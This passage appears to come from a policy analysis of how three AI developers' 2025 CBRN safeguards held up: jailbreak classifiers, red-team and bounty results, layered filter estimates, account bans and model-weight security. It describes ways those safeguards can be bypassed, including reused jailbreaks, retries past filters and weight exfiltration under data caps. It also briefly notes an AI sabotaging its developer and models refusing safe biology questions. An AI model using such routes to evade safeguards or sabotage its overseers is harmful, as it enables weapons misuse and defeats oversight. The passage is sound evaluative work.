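The 99.7 per cent figure covers evasion, but only by known techniques. About 30 of the 10,000 items got through, and an attacker who finds one technique that works can reuse it. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, which can't be adapted after a failure as a human attacker's can.

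The last comparison is the best evidence that the smaller classifiers were not weaker. The earlier system missed 6.9 per cent of the old attacks, while the release candidate missed 1.7 per cent. But the comparison probably makes the newer system look better than it was, because the testers had written and refined those attacks against an early prototype and had never seen the release candidate.

In the pre-launch bounty, testers also attacked the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, four days before Claude Opus 4's release. The bounty on Opus 4 opened on release day. This and other late testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of underlying model makes little difference, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible for how hard the classifiers are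 to bypass, but a more capable model may give more dangerous help to an attacker who bypasses them, so a test on an older model could understate the harm.

### Anthropic's reading of "robust"

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted the Deployment Standard's phrase "robust to persistent attempts" as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths. It rejected the stricter readings that it had to guard against every path to harm, including quite unlikely ones, or that its safeguards had to be 100 per cent effective against the threats it had identified.

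Anthropic argued that it could not set a precise target because nobody can yet put a well-grounded number on the risk. It pointed out that its policy contains no standard as strict as the ones Anthropic rejected, and that the policy's requirements for repair and monitoring are based on the assumption that defences will sometimes fail. It also argued that demanding extraordinarily restrictive measures, with drawbacks out of proportion to their benefits, would go against the policy's description of good risk governance as "proportional" and "iterative".

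The safeguards did not have to be perfect, because a company that promises to repair jailbreaks promptly must expect some. The text also supports the view that they did not have to cover every path, since the threat-modelling criterion requires Anthropic to have mapped the threats "sufficiently", not completely.

But Anthropic had already set a standard that was stricter than significant obstacles and short of perfection. Its red-teaming criterion requires evidence that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, and an obstacle can be significant without making success that unlikely. When Anthropic made its ASL-3 rules less prescriptive in October 2024, it noted that for generally available systems "we still require passing intensive red-teaming".

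Anthropic expects a dangerous project to take weeks or months. The four people who completed the public challenge needed 50 hours on average, so someone equally skilled could find a jailbreak in a week or two, with most of the project still ahead. Anthropic also forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a 60-day project, that would allow up to 6 to 12 days of access, and an attacker could save up questions for those days. The company said it had no confident view on whether a novice could get enough help in a short period and then carry on alone.

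Most would-be attackers are less skilled than the four winners, and none of them has a grader to confirm that an answer is right. Anthropic also planned to repair its filters while attackers were still working on them. These points make an attack considerably harder and may well make it highly unlikely. But Anthropic had promised to demonstrate that through red-teaming, and its case relies partly on forecasts about attackers and about how quickly it could make repairs.

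The appeal to proportionality is weaker. Anthropic's policy ties "proportional" to the nature and extent of a model's risks, though it also aims to avoid hindering progress unnecessarily. If Anthropic can't meet a standard in time, the policy provides for interim measures that give the same assurance or, failing that, withdrawal of the model. Anthropic would seldom need those provisions if it could lower a standard because it was hard to meet. The policy uses "iterative" to mean measuring models regularly and adjusting safeguards as knowledge grows, which doesn't suggest that the standard is lower on the first day.

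### The classifiers against the four tests

The classifiers were running on Claude Opus 4 on release day, so they met the most basic test of readiness. Anthropic reported that they also worked consistently on its partners' platforms, but it kept the supporting documents private. Some vetted customers could use the model without the classifiers, which the standard permits if other controls give equal assurance.

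The classifiers covered too few kinds of weapon. Even on Anthropic's reading of the requirement, the company had to put obstacles in the most likely paths to CBRN weapons, but three of the four kinds had no real-time filter. Its argument that the safeguards were sufficient assumed that an attacker would pursue a weapon "in line with what we’ve built our classifier guards around", so it did not consider someone interested in chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was lower against approaches it had not focused on, which it thought less likely. It could have used an interim measure there, such as passing chemical questions to a weaker model, but it reported none.

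Anthropic ran automated tests and some human attacks on the near-final classifiers, but the two human tests with published results in any detail used older systems. Cunningham and colleagues later reported on a "last-generation" system that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the pre-launch bounty. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer every target question in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after 27 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues do not state whether this system was configured exactly as it was at launch. If it was close, the classifiers were a real obstacle, but skilled people could get past them in less than a working week.

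Anthropic kept the Deployment Standard's wording on misuse unchanged before it had to meet the standard; its 14 May amendment concerned security against insiders. But outsiders learned only from the safeguards report that Anthropic took "robust" to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths. For biological weapons, Anthropic's evidence fits that reading well but does not show that a persistent attacker was highly unlikely to succeed. Anthropic published no test of the release-candidate classifiers for the other weapons covered by the threshold.

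## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's filters, monitoring and account enforcement

OpenAI organised its protections for ChatGPT agent around a taxonomy of biological content, which served much the same purpose as the constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers. To create it, OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity specialists to map the stages an attacker would go through to obtain and use a known respiratory virus. The company then identified critical steps, where failure would stop or badly delay an attacker and where a model could play a central part. It planned for novices, the group named in its threshold, and for experts seeking help with known biological threats.

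The taxonomy has three main classes:

- Biological weaponization: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology: help that would meaningfully improve someone's ability to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent. Work on vaccines and medicines can fall into this class.
- Low-risk dual-use biology: general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

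OpenAI claimed that with the resulting safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It also claimed that if some harmful help did reach a user, it would detect this and respond before the misuse led to severe harm.

### One request through ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. If a user asks for detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, the model should therefore decline or keep its answer general.

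If it answers in detail anyway, two filters check the answer before it reaches the user. A fast topical classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning monitor, which is a model that reasons through the content, assigns it to a class in the taxonomy. The system blocks the answer if the user should not see content in that class. These filters run on all of the agent's traffic and check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

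OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, decide whether to ban the account, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police.

OpenAI describes its safeguards as defence in depth and says an attacker "would need to bypass our model refusal behavior and all layers of system protection". This overstates the protection gained by combining the two filters. The reasoning monitor checks only the content that the topical classifier sends to it, so dangerous content gets through if either filter misses it. The topical classifier presumably saves a lot of computing power, but it can't increase the share of dangerous content that the system catches.

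The published design also omits chemistry, although OpenAI designated the agent High for both biology and chemistry. The taxonomy covers only biology, and the topical classifier forwards only biological content. The April monitor on o3 had reportedly covered chemical threats too, but OpenAI did not say whether the July version still did. If not, OpenAI relied mainly on refusal training to prevent chemical weapons misuse, as Anthropic had.

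### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested each layer separately and published the results.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Challenging prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Safe output on 0.879 |
| Refusal training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | Safe output on 0.969 |
| Topical classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
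| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, with labels from biology experts | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

The monitor's recall looks low partly because OpenAI chose difficult test cases. They included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. In April, the monitor on o3 blocked 98.7 per cent of risky prompts in a simulation, according to CADE Project. The harder test could easily account for the difference, but OpenAI did not publish results for both versions on the same test.

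The precision figure means that about 35 of every 100 items the monitor flagged in this test were harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to get high recall, and warned that the filters would sometimes block safe uses. Precision also depends on how much of the material is dangerous, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

OpenAI published a minimum required score only for the topical classifier, which had to catch at least 95 per cent of biological content and did. It published scores for the reasoning monitor and the refusal training, but not the minimums they had to meet. The full Safeguards Report may contain those minimums. Such a report was new for OpenAI, which had not needed one for o3.

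### How much would get through

The three layers' scores can be combined into a rough estimate by assuming that the layers fail independently, so a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.

Take 1,000 of the red-teamers' prompts. The model gives an unsafe answer to 121 of them. The topical classifier recognises about 116 of those answers as biology and passes them on, and the reasoning monitor blocks about 97. The other 24 reach the user. As a formula, the share that gets through is

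$$0.121 \times (1 - 0.960 \times 0.838) \approx 0.121 \times 0.196 \approx 0.024$$

So the two filters together would miss about 20 per cent of dangerous content. About 2.4 per cent of the hardest prompts would get past all three layers, and the same calculation gives about 0.6 per cent for prompts that resemble real traffic.

The model and the reasoning monitor probably do not fail independently, though. Both are language models that OpenAI set up to apply the same taxonomy, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other. Attackers also keep the prompts that work, which favours those that get past several layers at once. Anywhere from none to all of the 121 unsafe answers would reach the user, depending on how often the model's and monitor's failures coincide. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested the agent before launch, called the monitoring a potential single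 point of failure.

The figure could also be below 2.4 per cent. The filters check each turn of a conversation at several points, so they have more than one chance to catch the same exchange. And an answer has to be fairly explicit to help a novice, which should make it easier to recognise than the prompt that produced it.

The test sets also differ. The topical classifier's 0.960 is its recall for biology in ordinary conversation, most of which is harmless and undisguised. It may do better on overtly dangerous biology and worse on biology that someone is trying to hide. The monitor's 0.838 comes from a set with many examples its predecessor got wrong, so it probably understates performance on typical dangerous requests. The 2.4 per cent figure could be too high or too low, and is best taken as an indication of scale.

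On that scale, repeated attempts matter a lot. An attacker with a 2.4 per cent chance per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts, if the attempts were independent. One success would still be far from the sustained help that OpenAI believes a weapons project needs, unless the attacker had found a jailbreak that works repeatedly. CADE Project noted that the April simulation did not account for people who try again in different words, and that OpenAI relied on human monitoring to deal with them. The filters can therefore support OpenAI's claim only alongside account enforcement.

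OpenAI also acknowledged that users could sometimes briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the record of the agent's actions, before the system blocked the final answer. It judged that these fragments would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm, but gave no measurement. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had checked how often harmful text got out before their prototype stopped it.

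### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether the product as a whole helped people without relevant training. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers, it recruited contractors with scientific and technical backgrounds outside biology. They spent at least a day getting familiar with the agent and then took two one-hour quizzes. In one they could use search engines and other resources but no language model, and in the other they had ChatGPT agent. Each quiz asked for 10 to 15 long answers about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin, with partial credit for specificity and completeness.

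| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

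$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{agent}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no agent}}}{s}$$

The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 22 points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so a large effect would have been an improvement of about 13 points on the abrin quiz or 16 on the anthrax quiz. The observed effect size (*d*) for abrin was about 0.26.

OpenAI tested whether the true effect was larger than 0.6 and obtained p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values so close to 1 are reasonable evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. For abrin, the intervals include effects from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

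The design further limits what the result shows. The group sizes suggest that people took one topic without the agent and the other with it, so each row of the table probably compares different people. According to OpenAI's description, the agent was available in the second quiz, when participants had more practice but may have been tired. Nobody took the quiz with a model without safeguards, so if the agent helped little, that could be because the safeguards worked, because the model had little to offer beyond a search engine, or because an hour was too short to get much out of it.

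The time limit is the most serious problem, because OpenAI's threat model involves weeks or months of probing. Seven experts who tried an unguarded version of the agent for OpenAI found that "the real threat comes when a resourceful novice is willing to persist". A one-hour quiz is too short to test that persistence. Yet OpenAI relied on this study when it assessed the risk that users might assemble dangerous information from harmless-looking pieces over several sessions. It considered that risk low because "novices were unable to gain significant uplift". The study supports only the narrower conclusion that an hour with the guarded agent did not greatly improve written answers.

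### Bans and the two-day drill

OpenAI tested its enforcement process during red-teaming. For two days it sent the testers' traffic through the automated and human review it planned to use on customers. Every tester active in that period was queued for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts.

The drill showed that the process worked from end to end, and Anthropic published no comparable exercise for its own bans. But the test was easy because red-teamers attack a system far more often than a cautious criminal would, and OpenAI routed their traffic into the process, so reviewers did not have to find them among millions of ordinary conversations. OpenAI did not report how long the bans took, how many accounts were involved or how many innocent customers the same settings would have sent to review.

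Speed may not be critical, since a ban after several days could still interrupt a project that takes months, provided the attacker could not come back. OpenAI mentioned measures against people who use several accounts but did not report testing them, and no testers in the drill tried to return.

### The trusted access programme

OpenAI's strict limits on dual-use biology affect researchers with good reasons to ask about it. OpenAI had not finished its trusted access programme by release day. The programme was meant to give vetted institutions what OpenAI had called "maximally helpful models", which would answer questions on dual-use topics in detail while the system still blocked weaponization.

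The delay in trusted access did not make the agent less safe. The programme was optional under OpenAI's framework, and without it the full set of filters applied to every customer. The delay did disadvantage researchers, who remained subject to those filters. OpenAI's red-teamers, all with relevant doctorates, flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about safe biology.

In July 2026, OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* still described the programme as something "we are building". By then the company had opened a narrower route to access through a specialised biology model, which *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced on 16 April 2026, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI offered the model to selected enterprise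 customers doing legitimate research with strong security and governance controls. Eligible organisations worldwide could get access from September.

### Two outside assessments

A week after the release, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed OpenAI's evidence in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*. Stein-Perlman observed that OpenAI was arguing for the first time that a system was safe because of its safeguards, not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman judged the refusal training and the monitor "moderately robust" but warned that sophisticated users might get past them more often than the test scores implied. Stein-Perlman thought the weakest assumption was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system, and expected banned users to open other accounts.

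Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biosecurity programme of NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave a more favourable assessment in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised the precautionary designation, the detailed system card and the use of outside testers, described the taxonomy as a traffic-light system, and offered the whole approach as a model for other developers.

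Teran and Stein-Perlman disagree less than their tone suggests. Teran also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect and stop malicious users, which are roughly the points where Stein-Perlman thought the case was weak. Teran wrote that the real test would come in the following months. They differ in that Teran was mostly assessing the plan and Stein-Perlman the evidence that it worked.

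OpenAI's main effort went into blocking individual answers, and its filter scores measure that blocking. Its published evidence doesn't support Teran's view, which credited the company with focusing on patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. Detecting those patterns is part of account enforcement, and the evidence for that is the two-day drill.

OpenAI's conclusion was also more modest than its claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm. The company accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the risk sufficiently minimised because such a jailbreak would be hard to find, people who tried might lose their accounts, and it expected to learn of public jailbreaks and fix them. The July evidence makes it plausible that jailbreaks were hard to find, but there is little evidence that bans would stop a determined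 person.

### The move to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, 21 days after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI put the same filters on GPT-5. It made another precautionary designation for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the filters covered all traffic to that model and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. It does not list the fast model that handles most everyday questions among those covered, and OpenAI did not designate that model High.

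OpenAI reran its two refusal tests on the new models, which it had trained with a new method called safe completions. This method rewards a model for keeping its answer safe rather than for deciding correctly whether to refuse.

| Model | Safe output on red-teamers' prompts | Safe output on prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
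| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

gpt-5-thinking did better than ChatGPT agent on the red-teamers' prompts, but this overstates how well it would resist attack. The testers wrote those prompts while attacking the agent, and people who attack GPT-5 itself can adapt to it. On the other set, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers to 4.3 per cent of prompts, slightly more than the agent's 3.1 per cent.

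OpenAI reprinted the July test figures for its filters, explaining that they used the same models as before and that it therefore "did not conduct additional testing". That is understandable for the topical classifier, whose task had hardly changed. The argument is weaker for the reasoning monitor, because it checks what a model writes, and a new model with new training may write differently. The July figures do not show how well the combination of model and filters released in August worked.

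Testers attacked that combination in nearly final form. OpenAI had a prototype of the monitoring running during its red-teaming of GPT-5, and the UK AI Security Institute had been attacking the company's biology safeguards since May, as OpenAI later recounted. In one of OpenAI's campaigns, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks. They reported 46 potential ones, and OpenAI considered the information in three of them specific enough to be of practical use. It said the monitor "would have" blocked those three, which is weaker evidence than a record of the monitor blocking them during the test.

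Those 19 testers used the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI had never before offered a High model through the API, where enforcement is harder than in ChatGPT. A ChatGPT ban removes one user, but an API customer may have thousands of users whom OpenAI can't tell apart, so banning the account would cut off all of them.

Unless a customer identifies its individual users, OpenAI can't easily tell whether the customer or one of those users is misusing the model, a difficulty it listed among the remaining risks. OpenAI therefore offered an optional field called safety_identifier, in which a customer labels each end user with a code. The company can then hold back answers to a suspicious user or block that user alone. But it would recommend the field only after seeing repeated harmful requests, and it "may" revoke access if the customer still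 declines to use it.

OpenAI's wording on blocking is also looser for the API. It wrote that it "may" withhold answers from flagged users until the monitor has cleared them, and in other cases "may" run the monitor while the model is still writing. This suggests that some API users could receive text before the monitor had finished checking it. Later that month, Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that some companies' protections seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they ran all the time.

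### Google DeepMind's measures for Deep Think

Google DeepMind described its protections for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in little more than a page. Like OpenAI, it started from threat models. Its own experts and outside partners worked out how an attacker with few resources might cause mass casualties, and looked for bottlenecks, the complex steps crucial to success. Google DeepMind aimed to stop the model from giving material help with an attack while still allowing harmless answers.

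Google DeepMind used what it called "model-level and system-level interventions" for Deep Think, without saying what they were. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, uses "model-level" for techniques such as training that change the model itself, and "system-level" for measures around the model that monitor, filter or restrict its inputs and outputs. By that definition, Deep Think had some kind of safety training and some kind of filter or restriction. Google DeepMind did not say explicitly that a classifier blocked dangerous answers, although it briefly mentioned "realtime" mitigations.

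The company also limited how much each person could use the model. Rate limits make sense if a weapons project takes many interactions, because they slow down both finding a jailbreak and using it. The company did not say what the limits were or explain how they would work against someone with several accounts.

Its monitoring had two tiers, but they worked differently from OpenAI's. An automated process reviewed past usage and flagged possible misuse, then people, including CBRN specialists, examined the flagged exchanges. Because this monitoring is offline, the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews it. Such monitoring can stop a long project partway through, but it can't replace real-time measures.

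Google DeepMind said only that, after human review, "egregious" cases were subject to "potential" account enforcement, which could include disabling the account. It did not mention measures to stop banned users from returning or a trial of the process like OpenAI's drill.

Google DeepMind stated that red teams continually tested the mitigations, including against universal jailbreaks, but it published no results. The card contains no recall or precision figures, attack success rates or review times. In it, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on automated tests of general content safety but sometimes refused harmless requests. Those tests cover policies on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, so they provide little evidence of how well the CBRN measures would withstand a determined attacker.

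As described, these measures were broader in scope than the other two developers', since they applied to CBRN attacks in general. Outsiders cannot check whether they worked equally well for all four kinds of weapon. AI Lab Watch suspected that the company mostly meant biology, and complained that it had given "almost no information about its safeguards". The unpublished safety case may have contained evidence that the measures were effective.

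Google DeepMind had another opportunity to publish such evidence three months later, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company disclosed there that further analysis had found Deep Think below the critical capability level (CCL). In the meantime, it had also rewritten the CCL to depend on expected harm at severe scale, and it did not specify which version it had applied to Deep Think. It found that Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the new alert threshold, but kept CBRN mitigations in place as a precaution.

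The November report is clearer about what those mitigations should block. An answer breaks the rules if it helps with an attack "in a concrete way", and is acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The report lists filters on users' queries only among guardrails that the company "may" use. It again describes continual red-teaming without giving the results. Its section on safety mitigations does not mention rate limits, offline review or account enforcement, so readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind still used these measures, which it had relied on for Deep Think in August.

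## Protecting the model weights from theft

A thief who runs stolen weights on other machines escapes the developer's filters, monitors and account bans. The stolen model would still have its refusal training, but the thief could remove it with further training. Anthropic expects removing it to be so easy that, according to a footnote in its policy, a model with published weights might be unable to pass the red-teaming criterion.

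Anthropic also can't recall stolen weights, whereas it can retrain a filter within days or weeks of learning about a jailbreak. Running a model as large as Claude Opus 4 takes expensive hardware, so a novice who obtained the weights might be unable to use them. A more capable thief could run the model and sell access to it, or publish the weights for anyone with the necessary hardware. Anthropic warned in May 2025 that theft would allow "persistent and unfettered access", which it thinks a weapons project needs.

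### Attackers in and out of scope

The ASL-3 Security Standard covers most attackers but not the strongest. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with a novel chain of attacks or by recruiting an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that can build new attacks using zero-days, which are flaws the software maker doesn't yet know about.

Anthropic justifies these exclusions by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists has little to learn from a model that is dangerous because it helps novices. That reasoning holds if the state keeps the weights to itself, but it doesn't cover a state that passes them on or loses them to someone else.

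Anthropic planned for six kinds of attack. Four are ways of getting in: through employees' devices, software suppliers, cloud systems, and physical break-ins or coercion of staff. The other two are turning a limited account into a more powerful one once inside, and getting the weights out.

### The main controls

Anthropic's most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are very large files, while its answers to customers are mostly short text, so a cap can allow normal traffic and still make the weights slow to copy.

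The time a theft takes is the size of the weights divided by the rate at which the thief can send them:

$$t = \frac{S}{f \times R}$$

Here *S* is the size of the weights, *R* is the cap, and *f* is the share of the cap that the thief can use without standing out from ordinary traffic. Anthropic has not published its caps or the size of Claude Opus 4, but its *Risk Report* (2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. Over an uncapped connection carrying 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take 2.3 days. A thief who used only a tenth of that cap to avoid attention would need 23 days.

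Security staff are much more likely to notice a theft that lasts 23 days than one that lasts 27 minutes. The cap is useful only if it applies to every route out and staff notice the theft. Compressing the weights would also shorten the theft.

The other three controls that Anthropic singled out are more conventional:

- Two-party approval: an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Someone who hijacks one employee's account therefore still has to persuade another person.
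- Allowlisted software: company devices run only approved programs. Anthropic says that this, combined with software that detects attacks, blocks "less sophisticated malware".
- Signed and reviewed code: in the most sensitive code repositories, every change needs a cryptographic signature that shows who made it, and some changes need extra reviews. Named teams are responsible for critical parts. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes.

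Two-party approval is probably weaker against a dishonest employee than against an outsider with a stolen password. An employee who works on the model can give a plausible reason for needing the weights, and the colleague who approves the request may have no cause for suspicion.

Anthropic had been planning most of this for some time. It publicly discussed two-party approval in July 2023. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 security controls and said that many were already in place. The list included multi-party approval, allowlisted software, code review and fake weights to lure intruders, but not limits on outbound data.

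### What was unfinished on release day

The limits on outbound data were in effect when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, but they were not yet as strict as intended. Anthropic called them "preliminary" and expected "over time" to lower them enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An exception might be a machine that is allowed to run unapproved software or an account that does not need a second person's approval. Most large companies have some exceptions, and a few well-understood ones may be harmless, but an attacker may need only one. Anthropic did not publish how many there were or whether any affected systems that hold the weights.

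Staffing is easier to check. Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just within the 5 to 10 per cent it had expected under its policy. In a company of 1,000 people, the margin would be two employees. Anthropic did not explain which jobs it counted as "security-adjacent".

The standard requires Anthropic to plan audits, but not to complete them before release. Anthropic expected the plans to include independent checks of its threat modelling, tests of whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and regular attacks by renowned outside experts. By May 2025, outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called "important suggestions" for improving it. Anthropic had also used simulated attacks to find oversights. It did not publish the results of the review or the simulated attacks, and it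 did not report an independent audit of the finished controls in operation.

Anthropic did hold several general security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These are evidence of a well-run security programme, but they do not test whether a criminal group could steal a model. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit examines how controls perform over months, so it could provide little evidence about controls that Anthropic had only just installed.

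Anthropic was also less direct about security than about misuse. It wrote that it believed its deployment measures made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. For security, it matched its controls to each criterion and said it was implementing the standard, which implies that it thought it complied. But it never stated outright in its May report that it was "highly protected against most attackers", as the standard requires.

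### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the footnote on its own employees, one of several commitments that changed around that time.

| | Version 2.1, from 31 March | Version 2.2, from 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promised | Controls "to mitigate most insider risk" | Controls "to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Who was out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
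| How it defined these groups | No definition | A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request it for a limited time. |

Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" here depends only on access, not skill. An engineer qualifies if the job involves requesting time-limited access to the relevant systems. The two-party approval system, which is designed to handle these requests, still makes theft harder for such insiders, but after 14 May the standard no longer required Anthropic to be protected against them.

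Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and explained in the policy's changelog that the danger at this threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk. The Security Standard also applied to models that can automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger was the AI itself sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

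The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, since anyone can try to find a jailbreak but few people can access the weights. However, a single theft could also give many people a model without safeguards if the thief published the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this objection the day after the release. He pointed out that as models become more valuable, people will have reasons to steal them that are unrelated to weapons, and the weights could then spread to people who want weapons.

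Greenblatt also doubted that the number of employees was small. Anthropic did not publish the number or explain what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase includes every system on which staff can work directly with the weights, it could cover a large share of technical employees.

Greenblatt also argued that outside criminals typically hack an employee and use that person's access, so a company that isn't protected against its employees may not be protected against organised crime either. This is partly right, because a hacker who controls an engineer's laptop can do much of what the engineer can. But the hacker doesn't have the engineer's physical security key and can't easily talk a colleague into approving a request. Anthropic could therefore be well protected against hijacked accounts and still be vulnerable to its own employees.

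### Did Anthropic meet the old requirement?

Greenblatt's more serious concern was that Anthropic might have broken its policy before amending it. The policy sets conditions for when the company may "deploy or store" a model, because thieves can steal a model before its release. Anthropic therefore needed ASL-3 security once it found that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, normally some time before release. If the controls ready at that point satisfied the old footnote, Anthropic had no obvious reason to change it. Greenblatt suspected that they satisfied only the new one, which would mean the company had been out of compliance for a time.

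Greenblatt also listed innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. It could, for example, have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the amendment took effect.
- A late security review, which the standard did not require, may have found a weakness. Anthropic could have covered it with temporary measures until it changed the policy.
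- Anthropic may have decided that the model needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, so that the old footnote never applied to it. Greenblatt hoped this was wrong, because the decision would then have come at most eight days before release.

The policy expressly allowed temporary measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. Anthropic did not report using any. It also did not say in its changelog or May report whether its controls had met the old wording.

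A breach is hard to prove because Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most" insider risk without defining "most", so it could argue that the promise had always allowed for a few trusted people with access. Anthropic may also have made the amendment because it noticed, shortly before it had to comply, that it had promised more than it thought the threat required.

In May 2025 Anthropic had argued that protection against sophisticated insiders was unnecessary, but in February 2026 it gave a different reason for excluding them. It wrote in its Risk Report that defending against them and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If Anthropic could not defend against these insiders in February 2026, it probably could not in May 2025 either. This makes Greenblatt's suspicion more credible, though it does not settle whether the old footnote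 had required that defence.

Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was great, and had some sympathy for the view that weight security matters less for this threshold than for automated AI research. Greenblatt also thought other companies' security commitments were worse. Greenblatt's broader complaint was that outsiders had to trust that Anthropic was complying with its policy. The policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards work.

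### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic serves Claude partly through data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the safety of its weights depends on the security of those companies' machines. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of the standard, which covers theft by corporate espionage teams. If an executive at a cloud provider ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

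Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. In May, Anthropic had listed its requirements for partners, including access approval, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insider threats. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote in an email that the May amendment addressed the concern.

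Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made the same point publicly. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies, which is roughly how the US government's cybersecurity agency uses the term. On that reading, the amendment had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and said the main worry at this level of capability was individual terrorists or small groups.

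Habryka, who had asked between 5 and 15 people, replied that hardly anyone outside Anthropic would read the policy that way. Habryka wrote that readers would expect the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, but that it might cover 2,000 to 3,000 if it included data-centre staff. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

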